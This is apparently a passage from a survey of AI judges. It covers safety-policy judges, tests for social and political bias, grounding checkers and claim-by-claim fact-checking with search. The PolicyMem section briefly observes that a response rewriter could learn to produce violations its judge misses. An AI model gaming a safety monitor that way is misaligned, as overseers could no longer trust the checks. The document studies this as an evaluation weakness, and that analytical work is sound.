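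When the library grew from 10 to 50 policies, the share of correct policy selections fell from 99.4% to 97.1%, but the average F1 of the verdicts rose from 86.1% to 87.9%. These libraries are small, however, and RePolicy assumes that one of the policies covers the case. A real organisation's rules may overlap, be outdated, or not cover what the agent has just done.

PolicyMem, which Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, describe, does without a separate selection step and compares each response with every policy at once. A language model converts the text of each policy into a small set of directions in an abstract space, called a subspace. It converts the request and response together into an arrow z of length 1 in the same space. The evidence that the response violates policy p is

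eₚ = ‖Uₚᵀz‖²,

where the columns of Uₚ are the directions belonging to the policy. This is the squared length of the part of z that lies within the policy's subspace, so it is always between 0 and 1. If z is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a policy covers only the first direction, the evidence is 0.36. For a policy that covers the first two directions, it is 1.

A final component classifies the response as safe or unsafe using only the scores for each policy, not the response itself. These scores also show which policies the response seems to violate, and the system passes the text of those policies to a second model that rewrites the response. The judge then checks the new version. Because the same judge also selected the rewriter's training examples, the rewriter could learn to produce violations that the judge misses.

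On five safety benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 88.7% for unsafe responses, against 86.3% for WildGuard, the best of the other guards tested. Systems that only retrieve text did much worse. Class-RAG, which retrieves similar labelled examples and gives them to a classifier, reached 66.9% with a model of the same size. The comparison supports training the judge to use policies as well as storing them, although a larger model might make better use of retrieved examples.

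Adding a policy to PolicyMem requires only its text. Bei and colleagues added the policies of Aegis 2.0, one of the five benchmarks, without giving the judge any labelled examples from it. The judge detected harmful responses at 92% of the level of a judge trained on that benchmark. It was much worse at naming the violated policy, with a mean average precision (a measure of how highly the judge ranks the right policies) of 0.27, and needed 50 labelled examples per policy to reach 93% of the fully trained level. The judge had already learned about similar harms from the other benchmarks, which probably explains why it could detect violations before it could tell the new policies apart. A policy on an unfamiliar subject might need labelled examples even for detection.

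## Judges of social and political bias

Social bias is the unfair treatment of people because of characteristics such as race, gender or religion. Political bias favours one political side over another. A judge can recognise some bias from a single sentence, such as "blind people are worthless". But it can detect much bias only by comparing answers about different groups, because each answer looks reasonable alone.

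### Why one answer is often not enough

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an example in which they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and, separately, Christianity. When asked about Islam, the model declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion. It instead criticised specific laws, governments and extremist movements, and stressed that Muslims are diverse. When asked about Christianity, it gave a long critique under ten headings, including abuse cover-ups, colonialism and sexual shame, with a short qualification at the end.

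A judge that saw only one of the answers could reasonably pass it, the first as careful or the second as frank. Comparing them shows unequal treatment, because the model blamed governments and extremists for the harms in one case and the religion itself in the other. The comparison does not show which answer is better, and the model could remove the difference by being equally blunt or equally cautious in both cases.

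### Recognising biased statements

The first specialised judges of social bias assessed one text at a time. For *BiasAlert*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a database of 41,000 biased statements, covering seven types of bias, from social media posts that people had labelled. A retrieval program finds the entries most similar to each new text and adds five of them to the prompt for comparison. The judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, identifies which group the text describes and how, checks the retrieved examples, and gives a verdict and the type of bias.

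BiasAlert was trained on part of RedditBias, a set of labelled Reddit comments, and tested on the rest. It was right 84% of the time, against 61% for GPT-4 and 59% for Llama Guard. On CrowS-Pairs, a dataset not used in its training, its accuracy was 70%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 and 76% for OpenAI's moderation tool.

Fine-tuning helped more than retrieval. With step-by-step instructions alone, the original Llama model reached 51% on RedditBias. Fine-tuning raised this to 74%, and adding the retrieved examples raised it to 83%. Retrieval improved GPT-4, which had no fine-tuning, from 62% to 67%. The retrieval program often cannot connect a veiled insult with the openly biased statements in the database.

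*BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) uses written criteria instead of examples. Its judge first identifies the group and the behaviour attributed to it, and compares the text with definitions of bias from sociology. It then determines whether the writer is asserting a prejudice, reporting someone else's or denying it. Finally, it applies seven rules about matters such as overgeneralisation, stereotypes and unsupported claims. The last rule is meant to stop the judge from flagging a text that mentions a prejudice in order to criticise it.

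BiasGuard, a 14-billion-parameter model, was first trained on judgements that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated using these criteria. It then generated eight judgements of each training text, and further training made the correct ones more likely than the incorrect ones. The table shows its accuracy on five datasets, two of which, ToxiGen and RedditBias, also supplied training examples.

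| Judge | ToxiGen | Implicit Toxicity | SBIC | Gab Hate Corpus | RedditBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.8% | 54.3% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o with the criteria | 68.4% | 75.0% | 80.8% | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 70.3% | 45.0% | 51.6% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek 32B with the criteria | 70.8% | 62.4% | 93.6% | 68.0% | 71.6% |
| BiasGuard | 73.2% | 81.0% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 79.3% |

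Adding the criteria to GPT-4o's prompt raised its average accuracy across the five datasets from 59.0% to 74.0%. BiasGuard averaged 75.7%, so the prompt closed most of the gap between the two models. On SBIC, a collection of social media posts, both general-purpose models in the table beat BiasGuard when given the criteria. BiasGuard's main benefit may be that it is small enough to run cheaply.

People labelled much of this data, but other studies use a model's labels. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label whether other models' reasoning was biased, then scored a smaller judge against those labels. As with *TRACE*, the scores therefore measure agreement with the labelling model.

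### OpenAI's and Anthropic's political tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of its question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

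The judge, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user did not request a one-sided account
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. The reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero either, so a low score is not clear evidence of bias.

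This judge reads one answer at a time, so it could miss a difference like the one between the answers about Islam and Christianity. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares answers directly. The test contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 mostly American topics. In one pair, for example, one request favours Democratic healthcare policy and the other favours Republican healthcare policy. The tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories.

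Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both answers and chooses whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. Anthropic's documentation for the test, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, defines a pair as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 0.5. If the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45, the pair fails even though "similarly helpful" is the most likely choice. The judge also rates each answer for refusals and for acknowledging opposing views.

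| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Because a Claude model was judging other Claude models, Anthropic repeated part of the test with other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Most pairs were even-handed, so judges could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.76 with Opus and only 0.55 with GPT-5.

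### Paired tests in 2026

Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, built a stricter test from 50 pairs of topics such as socialism and capitalism. One judge scores how helpful each answer is. A second reads both answers together and looks for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as selective evidence or applying more scepticism to one side. The two scores measure different faults, since a model that hedges about everything is balanced but unhelpful, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user wants is helpful but may slant each answer.

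They also ran Anthropic's test on newer models, which shows how much the result depends on the standard.

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Balanced writing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training for consistency | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

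GPT-5.5 looks nearly unbiased on one test and heavily biased on the other. Both results may be correct, because two answers can be similarly helpful even when one contains more loaded language.

The last row is for a model that Phan and colleagues trained using rewards from judges. To define balance, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. If one of Gemini's answers is more extreme than the other, the trained model will learn a skewed midpoint. They did use a different model, GPT-5.5, to judge the final results.

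Another problem with comparing socialism and capitalism is that the two really are different. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by changing only the countries' names. It used 61 fictional scenarios about violations of international law, set in places with invented names, with one country as the aggressor and another as the target, and then swapped the two countries. Seven models classified the violation, rated its severity, and defended each side.

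Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and gave 0 to 3 points for differences in each of five areas: wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. Wording differs, for example, when the same action is called a "security operation" if one country does it and an "invasion" if another does.

Long answers always differ somewhat, so a score above zero means little without a baseline. Abboud and colleagues therefore included fictional countries and real countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany, as controls. All seven models treated rival countries less evenly than these controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points out of 15. Abboud and colleagues also tested rewording the opening sentence without swapping the countries. The answers still differed, but swapping rival countries increased the difference by another 1.24 points.

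Refusals complicate the comparison. GPT-OSS-120B had the best score partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. Qwen3.5-122B had the worst, and in 22.3% of scenario pairs involving rival countries, it rejected the premise for only one country.

Measuring political bias in countries with several major parties requires comparing more than two answers. *Polistemics* (2026) measures how well a model's answers about each party follow a set of criteria, and reports the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated parties. In Germany, the average gap was 4.7 percentage points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. The gaps were largest when the models had incomplete information about the parties' positions.

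### Can a biased judge measure bias?

The main objection to all these judges is that each applies one disputed standard of fairness and may share the bias it is supposed to detect. The standards conflict, for example, when a user requests a one-sided essay. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) treats writing the essay faithfully as neutral and refusing as a failure. Under the rules of Phan and colleagues, the essay may lower the model's score for balanced writing. *Poli-Bias* counts refusing both versions of a request as equal treatment.

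Equal treatment may also be wrong when the evidence favours one side. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges agreed on 93.9% of labels overall but only 88.6% on climate change. They often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus as fact amounts to taking a position. Goldfarb and colleagues count it as a fault to present strong and weak evidence as equal. A judge that applies this rule needs factual knowledge to assess neutrality, because it must distinguish strong evidence from weak.

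One reply to critics of a judge's criteria is to publish them. Anthropic released its prompts and data, so critics can see the criteria and rerun the test with different ones. But judges can interpret the same criteria differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when one answer in a pair merely observed that the issue was complex, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair while Claude marked it as a failure. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

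Developers can also use several judges. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) adapted Anthropic's method to 16 languages and 11 models. Three judges from different developers rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs even-handed. However, they agreed on the worst topics (gender, immigration and climate change) and on which side the models favoured. Judges may therefore be more reliable at identifying the direction of a bias than at measuring its size.

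Several judges can still share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen from the left, centre and right of the models tested, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91). On a scale where positive numbers are left-wing, they gave a left-leaning test answer 50.1 on average and a right-leaning one −62.3. They gave a balanced answer 15.5 instead of 0. Averaging the judges' scores did not remove this gap, but with only one balanced answer, it is hard to tell whether the judges or the answer leaned left.

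A third reply is to test the judge itself by hiding or swapping the groups' names. Abboud and colleagues had Claude rescore some pairs with the countries' names masked. On a measure where 1 means identical scores, agreement with the original scores was 0.97, compared with 0.99 when Claude rescored the unmasked versions. The names therefore had little effect on this judge.

This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it doesn't show that the judge's standards for loaded language or a serious violation are fair. Masking is also harder outside invented scenarios, because a critique of Christianity is still recognisable after the word "Christianity" is removed.

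### Agreement with human raters

Human ratings provide an independent check on the models, but people also disagree about bias. The table gives the main results for political judges, but the rows are not directly comparable because the measures differ.

| Source and question | Raters with each other | Judge with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: is the pair even-handed? | 85% agreement | Not given |
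| Goldfarb and colleagues: is the answer neutral? | Alpha 0.72 | F1 0.86 |
| Goldfarb and colleagues: does it lean left or right? | Alpha 0.65 | F1 0.79 |
| Abboud and colleagues: how unequal is the pair? (all 50 pairs) | Kappa 0.75 | Kappa 0.50 |
| Abboud and colleagues: same question (randomly chosen half) | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.69 |

Anthropic notes that its model judges were more consistent than people, but that does not make them more accurate, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. The human raters' 85% agreement is also hard to interpret. GPT-5's 92% agreement and kappa of 0.55 imply that chance alone would produce agreement on about 82% of pairs. If the human raters' verdicts were just as lopsided, their agreement would be only slightly better than chance.

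Goldfarb and colleagues, most of them at the company Forum AI, got better agreement by giving raters a detailed procedure. Senior experts designed a flowchart that first sorts requests by type, such as a factual question, a request to argue one side or a question with a false premise, and then applies rules specific to that type. Two other experts used the flowchart to rate about 160 answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The two raters' agreement on which way an answer leaned still fell just short of the project's minimum of 0.67. The high F1 scores show that a judge can learn this panel's standard, but a different panel might have chosen a different standard.

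In *Poli-Bias*, Claude did noticeably worse on the full set because half the pairs in it were chosen for maximum disagreement. A second judge, GLM-4.7, agreed less with the raters (a kappa of 0.33) and scored rival countries' pairs 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude did. The two judges still ranked the seven models in almost the same order. Abboud and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to compare models, not to decide whether a particular pair is biased.

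*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Three volunteers and three model judges rated how far 100 answers leaned left or right. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.626, so one set explains only about 39% of the variation in the other. These answers came from the part of the study where the judges disagreed most, so the correlation may be higher elsewhere.

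Finding out whether people with different politics would agree requires a larger survey than two or three raters. Harrison (2025) describes one such study, co-written by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics.

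## Checking an answer against a supplied text

A claim is grounded if the supplied text supports it, and true if it matches the facts. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug whose recommended dose is 50 mg in a 2015 guideline and 100 mg in a 2026 one. If the newer guideline is right but a judge of grounding receives only the older one, the judge should accept "The recommended dose is 50 mg", which is grounded but false, and reject "The recommended dose is 100 mg", which is true but not grounded. The judge cannot detect the error because nothing in the supplied text points to it.

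Models often give answers that are true but not grounded in the supplied text. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models questions that people had typed into Google, together with retrieved Wikipedia passages. When retrieval missed the relevant paragraph and the model answered anyway, 16% to 29% of its answers were correct, presumably from memory. A grounding judge should reject most of these answers, so its verdicts are a poor measure of how much a model knows. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests grounding and knowledge separately.

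### How a grounding judge works

The judge receives a document and a claim, and returns one of three labels: supported, contradicted, or not enough information. Given the 2015 guideline, it should label the 50 mg claim "supported" and the 100 mg claim "contradicted". If the guideline does not mention pregnancy, the judge should label a claim that the drug is safe in pregnancy "not enough information". FEVER, a collection of about 126,000 claims labelled by people, uses these three labels.

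Many current judges apply a single label, "unsupported", both to claims the text contradicts and to claims it doesn't address, because neither belongs in a grounded answer. An operator then can't tell which claims need correcting and which need more evidence.

Checking a long answer may take a separate model call for every sentence. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduces the field's main public ranking, LLM-AggreFact, warns that checking an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as writing it. Running the full test cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model, which gave developers a reason to train small checkers.

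The company Vectara has used one of the earliest detectors, HHEM, to rank models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content. The ranking began in 2023, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. The older GPT-4.1 had a lower rate, 5.6%. These rates include the detector's own false alarms, so small differences mean little.

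### Training a small checker

A developer usually builds a checker by fine-tuning a small language model on pairs of documents and claims, each labelled by whether the document supports the claim. Human labels are expensive, so a larger model often writes the training examples. The examples must be difficult, or the checker will learn to accept any claim that shares enough words with the document.

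Claims that depend on several facts are useful for this. For example, "The bridge opened two years after the tunnel" depends on the opening dates of both. A language model can write a document that supports the claim by giving the two dates in separate paragraphs. Deleting one date produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. A checker can label both documents correctly only by finding and combining the two facts.

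In 2024, Tang, Laban and Durrett released MiniCheck, a small checker trained on synthetic examples that matched GPT-4 on this task. Bespoke Labs then trained a 7-billion-parameter version on examples written by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-MiniCheck* reports a score of 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 71.8% for Vectara's HHEM 2.1. The 7-billion-parameter model also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took about 200 milliseconds per check.

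A checker can also learn to name the type of error. The two small checkers in *InFi-Check* (2026) recognised over 91% of discourse errors, in which a text connects statements wrongly. GPT-4o recognised 51% and o3 39%. The gap was much smaller when the models only had to detect whether an error was present. On that task, the trained checkers had a balanced accuracy of about 93.5%, and GPT-4o had 90.0%. The checkers' developers also made the test, so it may resemble the checkers' training data.

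### Current checkers and frontier models

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets of human-labelled claims and ranks judges by their average balanced accuracy. In November 2026, the top single models were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with 79.5%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef with 79.0%, and both have 27 billion parameters. A 9-billion-parameter version of nimble scored 77.8%.

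The best score has risen by only about two points since the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. One of the 11 datasets, ExpertQA, lowers the average because none of the leading models scores above 61% on it. The labels have also been public for years, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the GauntletScore checker, combined two decision models with an unnamed general-purpose frontier model. They also tested each model alone on 2,992 claims.

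| Judge | Valid acceptance rate | Flaw detection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore (all three) | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The difference between the frontier model and the combined system is not statistically significant. The decision models come within two points of the frontier model but make different errors. Suppose a service checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. At these rates, decision model A would miss about 16 of the unsupported claims and wrongly reject about 100 supported ones. The frontier model would miss about 10 and wrongly reject about 193, so it is the better choice of the two if a missed error does more harm than about 15 false alarms.

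Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found the same pattern when they compared a decision model called Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra. These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's, which come from a different set of claims. Jev accepted more of the supported claims than Astra did (82% against 73%), but also more of the unsupported ones (23% against 14%).

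The difference in price was much larger. Checking a million claims would cost about $48 with Jev and $8,930 with Astra. Letting Astra reason for longer raised the price by a fifth and its score by 0.3 points, a gain well within the margin of error.

Do Rosario and Atef also simulated a cascade that used Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the remaining claims to Astra. The cascade matched Astra's balanced accuracy for about a third of the price. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence was little help in choosing which claims to send. The cascade also wrongly accepted 19% of unsupported claims, more than Astra did alone.

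Long texts remain difficult for small checkers. One of the 11 datasets pairs full news articles with summaries several sentences long, most of which are supported by the article. Decision model A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore, which checks each part of a summary separately, caught 33. Many of the errors that only GauntletScore caught were single wrong details, such as a time or a quantity, in an otherwise accurate summary.

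### Judging an answer whole or claim by claim

Those results seem to favour splitting an answer into atomic claims, but this method can miss omissions. Suppose a reference contains four facts and an answer gives two of them correctly. A judge that splits the answer would mark both claims as supported and may miss the two absent facts. Splitting the reference instead would show that the answer covers only two of the four.

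Zhang's *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, first posted in March 2026, compared the approaches under matched conditions. Each judge received the same question, reference and answer in a single call, with similarly detailed instructions, and labelled the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. In one version of the prompt, Zhang told the judge to assess the answer as a whole, using a short rubric. In the others, Zhang told it to split the answer, the reference, or both.

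The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers to each question. One answer was an exact copy of the reference, which almost every judge accepted. In ASQA, which has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI, whose questions ask for lists, the other answer contained about half of the reference's content and counted as partially supported. In TruthfulQA, the other answer was usually a common misconception and counted as unsupported.

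The approaches differed most on the partial answers in ASQA. The table shows how many of these each judge labelled correctly, and the average number of tokens Claude Opus 4.6 read and wrote per ASQA answer.

| What the judge splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Tokens (Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% | 493 |
| The answer | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 570 |
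| The reference | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% | 631 |
| Both | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% | 852 |

Judges that split the answer into parts detected fewer omissions than judges that assessed it as a whole with the rubric, which included completeness as a criterion. The original splitting prompt did not mention completeness, but in a smaller test, judges using that method still detected fewer omissions after it was added. Splitting both the answer and the reference cost the most and was less accurate than splitting only the reference.

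On QAMPARI, judging the answer as a whole was at least 99% accurate. Splitting the reference did no better and used about two-thirds more tokens. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was slightly more accurate than judging it whole for all four judges tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the difference was statistically clear for only two. A misconception contradicts the reference, so a judge can find it by checking the answer's claims.

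These results depend on counting incompleteness as a fault. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine that were originally labelled partial. One of the nine gave the date the 13th Amendment was ratified, while the reference also covered its passage. Under the new labels, splitting the answer performed slightly better than the other methods, and splitting the reference performed worst. In another test, judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of full answers written by Claude models, although some of those answers may really have been incomplete.

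A developer should decide what counts as a fault before choosing whether to split the reference or the answer. A summary of a drug's side effects should be complete, so splitting the reference makes sense. When a user asks one narrow question about a long document, most of the document is irrelevant, and a judge that requires full coverage will reject good answers. Splitting the answer works better in that case, and also for finding a single invented detail in a news summary.

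### Grounding alongside other criteria

In practice a judge often has to weigh grounding against other qualities. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, test this with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers, each with a supplied text. The judge must choose the better answer by applying four criteria in order. It first checks whether either answer wrongly refuses, or answers when the text lacks the information. It then prefers the more faithful (better grounded) answer. If the two are equally faithful, it prefers the more complete one, and if they are also equally complete, the more concise one.

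Xu and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the 20 judges, at 55.3%. The best model trained for judging, SFRJudge-70B, scored 51.4%. Stronger general-purpose models have since replaced o1, so the overall scores are out of date, but the differences between criteria are still informative. The table also includes the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which Xu and colleagues tested only on refusals and faithfulness.

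| The better answer | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers when the text has the information | 96.0% | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| Refuses when the text lacks it | 48.4% | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Is more faithful (questions) | 84.4% | 60.8% | 83.2% |
| Is more faithful (summaries) | 59.2% | 54.8% | 70.4% |
| Is more complete (questions) | 48.4% | 40.8% | – |
| Is more complete (summaries) | 63.7% | 53.4% | – |
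| Is more concise (questions) | 15.3% | 44.7% | – |
| Is more concise (summaries) | 27.0% | 36.1% | – |

MiniCheck nearly matched o1 at judging whether answers to questions were faithful to the supplied text, and beat it at judging summaries. This advantage comes partly from scoring each answer alone, which means that the order of the answers cannot affect MiniCheck's result and that guessing would give it 50%.

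MiniCheck did badly when the right response was to refuse, probably because a refusal contains little that a document could support. The other judges also had trouble with refusals, and often preferred a detailed answer with no basis in the text. Developers who want a chatbot to say when its documents lack an answer should test their judge on such cases separately.

o1 did worse than chance at recognising the more concise answer to a question, probably because of the preference for length that affects many judges. Telling judges exactly which criterion to apply helped only a little. Some verdicts were also right for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges, and their scores fell by about 20 points when a verdict counted only if the judge had used the right criterion.

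### Questions beyond the judge's knowledge

A reference is most useful when the judge could not have answered the question itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench question set. Six models answered all the questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect.

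Five of the models then acted as judges, using no reference, their own answer as the reference, or a reference written by a person. The table shows how well four of them agreed with the experts about which of two answers was correct, as measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
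| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On questions it had got wrong, Phi 4 did no better than chance. A human-written reference removed most of this gap, because the judge could compare two texts instead of solving the problem. When the judges marked one answer at a time, a reference raised GPT-4o's agreement on the questions it had got wrong from 0.16 to 0.81. The small Qwen model with a reference judged better than GPT-4o without one.

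Asking a judge to solve the problem first is a risky substitute for supplying a reference. It helped when the judge's solution was right, but when the solution was wrong, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell from 0.30 to 0.16 because the model was comparing answers with its own mistake.

A correct reference written by a model can work almost as well as one written by a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the judges was 0.61 with its answers as references and 0.69 with human-written ones. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain an error. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers they took from the MT-Bench test were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Having an expert check a model's answer may therefore be a cheaper way to get a good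 reference than having the expert write one.

These judges are old, and newer models can answer many more of the questions. They can therefore judge more of them without help, but the same problem should return on harder questions. A more expensive judge is not always safer. In a small study, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a frontier model solved one task in only one of three attempts, and as a judge it praised an answer containing the same misconception. A cheaper model solved the task all three times and did not accept the flawed answer. An operator can check any judge this way by having it answer a sample of questions with known answers, which cost a few pence per judge in the study.

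Adding more judges may not help, because they can share a gap in knowledge and agree on a false claim. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that estimates this risk and sends accepted claims it considers doubtful to a judge supplied with a text. Someone still has to find that text, usually by searching for evidence when no expert has written an answer.

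## Checking facts by searching for evidence

Most judges that search for their own evidence split an answer into atomic claims, look for evidence on each one, and report the share of claims that the evidence supports.

### One answer through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the physicist Niels Bohr, and it replies: "Niels Bohr was born in Copenhagen in 1885. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1922 and was a charming man. His son Aage won the same prize in 1970." The last date is wrong, because Aage Bohr won in 1975.

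The judge first splits the reply into five claims, about Bohr's birthplace, his birth year, his prize, his charm and his son's prize. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "His son Aage won the same prize in 1970" becomes "Aage Bohr, son of Niels Bohr, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1970". The judge drops the claim about charm because it is an opinion. For each of the other four, it writes a search query, retrieves passages and decides whether they support the claim. A small grounding checker can also make that decision. The evidence supports three of the four claims, so the answer scores 0.75.

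A mistake at any stage can change the score.

| Stage | Example of a mistake | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The judge turns Bohr's prize into three overlapping claims: he won a Nobel Prize, he won it in physics, and he won it in physics in 1922 | 5 of 6, or 0.83 |
| Making claims clear alone | The judge leaves "He won the prize in 1922" unchanged, and the search finds nothing about Bohr | 2 of 4, or 0.50 |
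| Dropping what nobody can check | The judge keeps the claim about charm and finds no support for it | 3 of 5, or 0.60 |
| Writing queries | A search for "Bohr birth year" leads to Niels's brother Harald, born in 1887 | 2 of 4, or 0.50 |
| Retrieving passages | No retrieved passage mentions Bohr's birthplace | 2 of 4, or 0.50 |
| Judging | The judge reads that Aage Bohr won the prize and overlooks the year | 4 of 4, or 1.00 |
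| Combining | The program treats the wrong date as undecided and leaves it out of the total | 3 of 3, or 1.00 |

Mistakes can also cancel out. If the judge overlooks the wrong year and fails to find Bohr's birthplace, the score is still 0.75, although two of the four verdicts are wrong.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied this method to biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. For an answer y that contains N atomic claims, the score is

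f(y) = (number of claims that Wikipedia supports) / N.

A model's FActScore is its average over all the questions it answers, leaving out those it declines.

Freelancers checked biographies of 183 people by hand, which cost about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues then tried to automate the checking. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies from memory, it estimated their score at 90.1%. Giving it Wikipedia passages lowered the estimate to 65.1%, much closer to the freelancers' 58.3%.

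A small Llama model, combined with a second statistical check, scored ChatGPT's biographies within 0.4 points of the human score. ChatGPT was more accurate as a judge of individual claims, but most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims, which skewed its average. The small model made more errors, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out. A judge that estimates a model's average score well may therefore be a poor choice for finding the errors in a single answer.

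FActScore assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, but news and scientific debates often do not. The score also does not penalise omissions, so a reply that gave only Bohr's birthplace would score 1.00.

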